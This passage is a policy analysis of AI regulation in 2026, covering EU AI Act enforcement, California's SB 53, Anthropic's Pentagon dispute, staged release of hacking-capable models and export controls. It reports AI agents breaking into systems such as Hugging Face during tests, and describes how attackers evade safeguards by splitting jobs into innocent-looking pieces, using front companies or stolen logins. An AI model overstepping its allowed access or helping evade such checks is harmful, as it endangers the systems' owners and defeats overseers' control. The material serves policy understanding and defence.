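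The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents became the first serious test of the EU AI Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the Commission's questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies. It had not fined anyone or recalled a model.

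The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, since both incidents happened during tests. Several lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption applies, the EU will have to wait until a dangerous model goes on sale before it can act, even though these models did damage before that stage.

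Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, said that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asked for the means to check figures such as training compute. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has begun its own tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which makes the EU less reliant on company disclosures for the models ENISA can obtain.

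### California: from the model to the developer

Many of the companies that the EU is trying to supervise are based in California, where the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so.

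Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

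The point about small models is a good one, but it supports covering more models, and the bill's failure left the large ones uncovered too. The point about high-risk settings repeats the argument for regulating uses, but a person at home asking for help with a nerve agent is not in a high-risk setting as the veto message uses the term.

A year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate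 danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 omits the most contested part of SB 1047, a general duty to take reasonable care. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $600 million for a violation of the EU rules.

California's law is clearer than the EU's on internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and the question of a research exemption does not arise. But California defines a reportable incident more narrowly than the EU does. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

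### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would go further than SB 53 and drop the compute threshold. In their example, the law would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing advanced, general-purpose AI. They compare this to banking, where regulators supervise the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

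Their case against thresholds for models rests partly on OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, the month of the veto. It beat many larger models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to define, because a regulator has to decide whether to count, for example, failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. If the law instead applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to test for those abilities. Some risks, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method, aren't tied to any one model.

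Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticize rules on uses. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a business could have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such a law would require paperwork from thousands of ordinary companies, while a spending threshold would affect only five to ten American developers.

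The main weakness of regulating companies is that small developers can build dangerous things, a problem Newsom also identified in SB 1047. Biological models are among those that most worry biosecurity experts, yet the Arc Institute, which made the DNA model Evo 2, spends far less than $1 billion a year on AI. A small company can also distil a large one's model. Which companies are covered also depends on whether the threshold is revenue or spending. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a start-up run by a founder of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion and had nothing to sell. A revenue test like California's would exempt it from the heaviest duties even if it trained a leading model, whereas a spending test might cover it.

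Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses would still have a role. Supervising a developer works best for dangers inside its own laboratory, which the EU is struggling to regulate. It can affect what a technician does with a downloaded model only by influencing what the developer does before release.

### What the rules cost in Europe

Most estimates of the Act's costs date from 2021 and concern the high-risk rules, which still don't apply. The Commission, which proposed the law, based its estimate on a study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. For an average high-risk system worth €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 and verification another €3,000–7,500, a total of 5–9% of the system's value.

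The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used figures from the same study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years and a fall of almost 20% in AI investment. It also estimated that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, nearly all of it to set up and run a new quality-management system. CEPS researchers replied that many companies already had such a system, and that the €31 billion wrongly applied the cost of high-risk systems to AI in general. Their criticism of the €31 billion figure is convincing, but the Commission's average understates the cost to a start-up that has no quality-management system. Neither side could observe a company complying with the final law.

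In November 2025 the Commission estimated that its whole package of digital reforms, which included the AI amendments, would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This time the Commission had an interest in a high estimate, because it was arguing for simplification.

The evidence on delayed products comes mostly from the companies that delayed them. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months later than in most other countries, after questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms when it held back its Apple Intelligence features in 2024, and European iPhone users got them about five months after Americans. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold a model that processes images as well as text because of Europe's "unpredictable" regulation. The underlying dispute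 was over using Europeans' personal data for training.

All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties for models applied, and they mainly concerned other laws. They show that European users wait longer for some AI products, but they can't be used to measure the AI Act's effect. Companies also rarely announce the products they decided not to build, so the public cases probably miss some of the products lost to regulation.

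## Limits on military use: Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon

The EU AI Act does not cover military use, and the United States has no comparable law for its own forces. When a lawful government wants to use a general-purpose model in war, the limits come from the law of war, the government's own policies and the supplier's contract. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department blacklisted the company, and two courts reached opposite results.

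### What a usage policy can do on a classified system

A usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with a model. The developer can back up that promise with safeguards on an ordinary online service, but it loses most of that ability when the customer runs the model on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes what Anthropic could do in each setting, and the government did not dispute that description.

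| What Anthropic can do | Commercial Claude | Claude on Pentagon systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a harmful request | Yes, in real time | No; a monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them |
| Block the request | Sometimes | No |
| Change or shut down the model | Yes | No; it can only offer a new model, which the department tests first |
| Enforce the usage policy | By technical means and by contract | By contract only |

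Suppose an officer uses Claude to choose targets for a drone that fires without human approval. The model might refuse, because its safety training stays in the weights. If it complies, Anthropic will learn of the breach only if an official, a contractor or a journalist reveals it. The company can then complain, sue or decline to supply the next model.

Technical safeguards can also hinder government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency whose work includes studying disease, used the commercial version of Claude. A filter meant to stop dangerous users blocked some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

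### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, their version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon knew of these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

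That autumn the department asked for the right to make "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the department would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs for national defence. The threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the department to use and too important for it to give up.

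Two days later Amodei refused. DW quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) points out that the two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous". An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the department's compromise wording would have let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

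### Who should set the limit

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not a software supplier, and that Congress, the courts and the law of war already restrict the armed forces. If every supplier added its own restrictions, a commander would have to remember which lawful uses each supplier allowed.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, gave two examples. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor was Palantir, a data-analysis company.

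Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Anthropic said in March that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Still, a commander can reasonably worry about a supplier that asks questions during a war. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

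Anthropic defended its two exceptions on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be needed. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

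The reliability argument rests on how a model fails, which its developer knows well. But the argument will weaken as models improve, and the department can test them for itself. The surveillance argument will get stronger, since a more capable model can be used to watch more people at lower cost. It is also more political, because a company would be forbidding something that Congress has not.

"Lawful" is a looser standard than it sounds. No American statute generally requires a human to approve each strike. The department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. The department's lawyers would also usually be the first to decide whether a secret programme was legal, and often no one would review their decision.

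Other critics trust neither side. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses including warfighting and intelligence. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing.

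From this point of view, Anthropic's exceptions are narrow. They protect Americans, but not foreigners, from mass surveillance, and they allow a model to recommend targets if a person approves them, even with only seconds to decide. Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has argued that Congress should set the rules. That would solve the accountability problem better than either side's proposal, but Congress has not done so.

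### The blacklisting and the two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose this ban.

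In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling.

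| | Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms | Manipulating a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
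| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, two to one |

The government's technical case changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later, after the company had explained that it had no access to deployed models, he discussed only the risk from updates in his next declaration. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, which Lin found hard to believe. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model capable of hacking.

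The argument about updates is stronger than the one about a kill switch, because the department needs new models to keep up and whoever trains them decides what they will refuse. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives.

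This reading would let the department use the same law against any supplier whose model refuses a lawful request, since every developer shapes what its model will do. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being labelled a threat. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

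On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rehears the case, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

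Neither court said the department had to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits are about whether the government can punish a supplier for holding to its terms, which affects how many suppliers will risk setting terms.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of punitive measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. That forecast was never tested, because Lin's preliminary order in March suspended most of the measures. More than 100 business customers had already contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

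### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the blacklisting. Under the agreement, the department could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. *The Information* reported in April that Google had agreed to the use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose", with a statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

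These clauses resemble Anthropic's two exceptions but restrict the department less. A ban that applies only where department policy requires human control will cover fewer uses if the department loosens that requirement.

OpenAI said it had also kept some technical control by running the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involving staff with security clearances. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei called this "safety theater"; he later apologised for the post. If the safeguards work as OpenAI described, they could block some requests that Anthropic could only have prohibited by contract. But a filter applied to a request to search location records cannot detect whether a court has approved the search. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, blocking a lawful request would also be a clearer case of manipulation than prohibiting it by contract.

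### What happens when the customer can switch

Before the dispute, Anthropic's terms may have discouraged some uses, because lawyers and contractors read contracts and a company like Palantir has reason not to breach one. There is no public evidence that the terms prevented any use or that any use broke them, and Anthropic had no way to check.

When the department objected, it could switch to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had already moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He claimed that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an interest in saying so, but even if the new models were somewhat worse, the department had found substitutes within about six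 months.

Under the formula for misuse prevented, even a perfectly enforced term has no effect if the customer can switch completely to another supplier. The two sides disagree about whether these uses count as misuse. Anthropic's limits could have held only if the other leading developers had insisted on the same ones. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers signed with the Pentagon. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. A department with several suppliers can much more quickly drop the next one that objects.

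Anthropic's refusal still delayed the department, drew public attention to the two uses, and may have helped lead OpenAI to add a clause on surveillance. A law passed by Congress would bind the department whichever model it used.

Armed forces can avoid suppliers' terms by using open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, although Llama's licence prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not cut off the researchers' access and had little prospect of suing the Chinese army. Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

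Many open-weight models come with no ban on military use, because standard open-source licences allow any use. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. An army can adapt them to military work without telling OpenAI. It may have to accept a weaker model than the best closed ones, and it needs its own engineers to adapt and maintain the model. For sorting intelligence reports or helping to plan supplies, these drawbacks may matter less than never having to negotiate with a supplier.

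## Access for vetted users: releasing hacking-capable models in stages

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies sold similar models. In April 2026 Anthropic was in a stronger position with its other customers, because it had built a model better at hacking than any its competitors had released. It kept the model's abilities intact but limited who could use them. IAPS, an American think tank, calls this "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026). The provider has to find out who its customers are, because attackers and defenders send the same requests.

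### Mythos, Glasswing and Fable

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally because it still had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Instead, it would give access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

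On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the underlying model is the same and only the safeguards differ. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable. If a request concerns hacking or looks like an attempt to distil the model, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it and the user is told. At launch, Opus 4.8 also answered most requests about biology and chemistry, including those a student might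 make when revising for a chemistry exam. Anthropic said that rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the rerouted requests were harmless.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a trick that works on many different requests), although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* recounts that the safeguards did not stop Amazon researchers from getting Fable to identify software flaws, and that the US government responded on 12 June by barring foreigners from both versions.

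### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI started with a wider group. It launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and in April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time.

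By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, which it described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In its example, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. A verified defender could get an exploit to try on a test system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group, would also try the exploit on a live system. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking.

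The two companies' policies have since become more alike. OpenAI limited its most permissive models to people it had checked more thoroughly, and in August it created two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defence and Daybreak Red for more advanced and offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Anthropic opened a version of Mythos to individual researchers in October.

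### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the government a part in these decisions. It told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and the government helps choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

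All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in that section authorises a licence requirement for new models. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing its own partners could easily overlook such organisations.

In late June, before the government had worked out the details, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had made such a request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them, while OpenAI said only that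 it had told the government they were participating. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and said it should not become the norm.

The general release followed on 9 July, so the restriction delayed access for most customers by about two weeks. OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request, but refusing would have been risky, because the government had used export law against Anthropic's newest models less than two weeks earlier.

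The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller AI developers were also unhappy because they could not see which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Keeping the tests secret makes sense because they could contain working attack methods and developers could train their models to pass them. It is much harder to see why the rules for choosing partners should be secret. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

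### How vetting works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers it introduced in October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work allowed | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
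| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of security-testing experience | Also authority to test such systems; the US government helps review |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A customer goes through roughly these steps, which combine what Anthropic and OpenAI have published:

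1. The applicant proves who they are. An individual may have to show a passport and take a live selfie, and a company gives its registration details.
2. The applicant secures the account, for example with a login that a fake website cannot steal. For the higher tiers, Anthropic also requires background checks on staff.
3. The provider relaxes some safeguards but keeps monitoring. OpenAI's systems can pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reads the conversation, and withhold the answer if it breaks the rules.
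4. If an account keeps raising alarms, the provider looks at its other conversations. Several weeks of activity reveal more about a customer's purpose than a single request does.
5. The provider can then restrict the account or close it.

Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, with some exemptions. This is awkward for a security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality. Attackers can also get around the checks by stealing an approved user's login, bribing an employee or setting up a convincing front company, or by dividing a job into parts that look harmless separately.

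### Why one detector is not enough

Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning attacks. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

> malicious accounts flagged = 100 × 0.9 = 90
>
> innocent accounts flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

The detector flags about 100,000 accounts, of which 90 are malicious. If each review took half an hour, checking them all would take about 25 people a year. Closing them all without review would stop most of the attackers but also cut off almost 100,000 honest customers.

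The result depends mainly on how rare attackers are. With a perfect detection rate, the provider would find only ten more of them. To make half the flags correct, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.0009%. A second check helps more. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones would remain flagged. In practice, two AI classifiers will often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

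This is why it makes sense for Fable to reroute requests. Nearly all the people affected are probably honest, but they still get an answer from a fairly good model. The same error rate would be unacceptable if each alarm closed an account.

Suppose instead that the provider gives its hacking tools only to 20,000 vetted accounts, and two of the 100 attackers pass the vetting. The same detector flags about 200 accounts. Most of these flags are still wrong, but one person could check them all in two and a half weeks. That person would already know each customer's name, employer and stated purpose. The other 98 attackers have only the general version, where the provider can block dangerous requests more freely because professional testers are supposed to use the vetted version.

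Staged access disadvantages defenders who have not been vetted. If 100,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to honest security workers, about 80,000 of those workers are left with the restricted version. Vetting also gives attackers a reason to concentrate on the 20,000 accounts with more access. In a group as small as Glasswing's, with about 200 organisations, criminals are more likely to get in by stealing a login than by applying for access, which explains the strict rules on account security.

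### What defenders found and what they fixed

Anthropic reported in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures show how much work remains after the model reports a flaw.

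| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Proved to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Proved to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had agreed to receive unchecked. Only 14% of the 530 had been fixed, but it was early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Many of these projects depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. An industry report cited by CyberScoop warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" as attackers found flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Companies repairing their own code did better, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks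 with Claude Opus 4.7. That model was already on general sale, so some of the benefit to defenders did not require special access.

Anthropic reported these figures itself and had an interest in making its model look powerful. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the independent research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of how well a model can write exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

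It was less certain that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Glasswing's free credits had also paid for much more searching. The best counterexample is curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose code other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

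The marginal risk of giving everyone a model that is much better at writing exploits is fairly clear, but the case for restricting the search for flaws is weaker. Anthropic's October tiers roughly follow this division, since individuals can get help confirming a flaw but only organisations can get full help writing exploits.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers told the model that they worked for a security company and gave it the job in small, innocent-looking pieces. They had broken into a few of the organisations by the time Anthropic banned their accounts. An identity check would have made the cover story harder to maintain, although a government can create a real company. The number of accounts a provider closes is a poor measure of success, because it doesn't show how many of the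 owners came back under another name or went to a competitor.

### Who is shut out, and for how long

Independent researchers have good reason to complain that they cannot apply on their own for Anthropic's exploit-writing tier. Manufacturers take a flaw more seriously when they see a working exploit, as Bratus argued about the export rules. The lower tier can be quick to join. One researcher described in AppSec Santa (2026) how Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon.

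Small companies can apply for Red Team Access, but a new testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a year of registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable ways to spot a fake company, but they also protect established firms from new competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos. Well-connected companies tend to be good at lobbying, but they may not be the ones with the most to protect.

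In August Anthropic began to offer a partial solution, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers can use a security product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a specific result, such as a suggested fix, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. This may be enough for a small hospital, but it isn't enough for a penetration tester.

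Allied governments' access depends on decisions by both Washington and the companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that people outside the process did not know how the framework would work. Britain has had more access than most, because both companies let AISI test their models. But AISI's testing does not give British hospitals and power companies permission to use the models, and Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier with the US government.

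Staged release is justified only if the defenders' head start outweighs these drawbacks. Anthropic predicted in June that many competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June, less than three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. OpenAI had safeguards too, so defenders kept some of their advantage. They lose much more of it once attackers can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards.

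Even a few months are valuable if the right organisations use them. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never have got access to Mythos. That is the best argument for starting with a small group of large suppliers. But this approach does nothing for a hospital that runs software written by its own staff, because nobody in the programme will check that software. The longer the restrictions last, the more such organisations will face attackers with similar capabilities before getting access themselves.

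## The June 2026 order to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's plan to give vetted defenders Mythos 5 and everyone else the more restricted Fable 5 lasted three days. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The order was the US government's first use of export law to cut off access to an AI model. It is still unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question.

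### From release to withdrawal

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the licence requirement |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering requests |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
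| 26 June | A second letter exempts listed partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | A third letter withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The shutdown seems to have taken longer. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute and getting replies for more than four and a half hours after the government's letter arrived.

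The partners on the 26 June list were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Four days later, he lifted the remaining controls. According to DW, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

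### The dispute over the bypass

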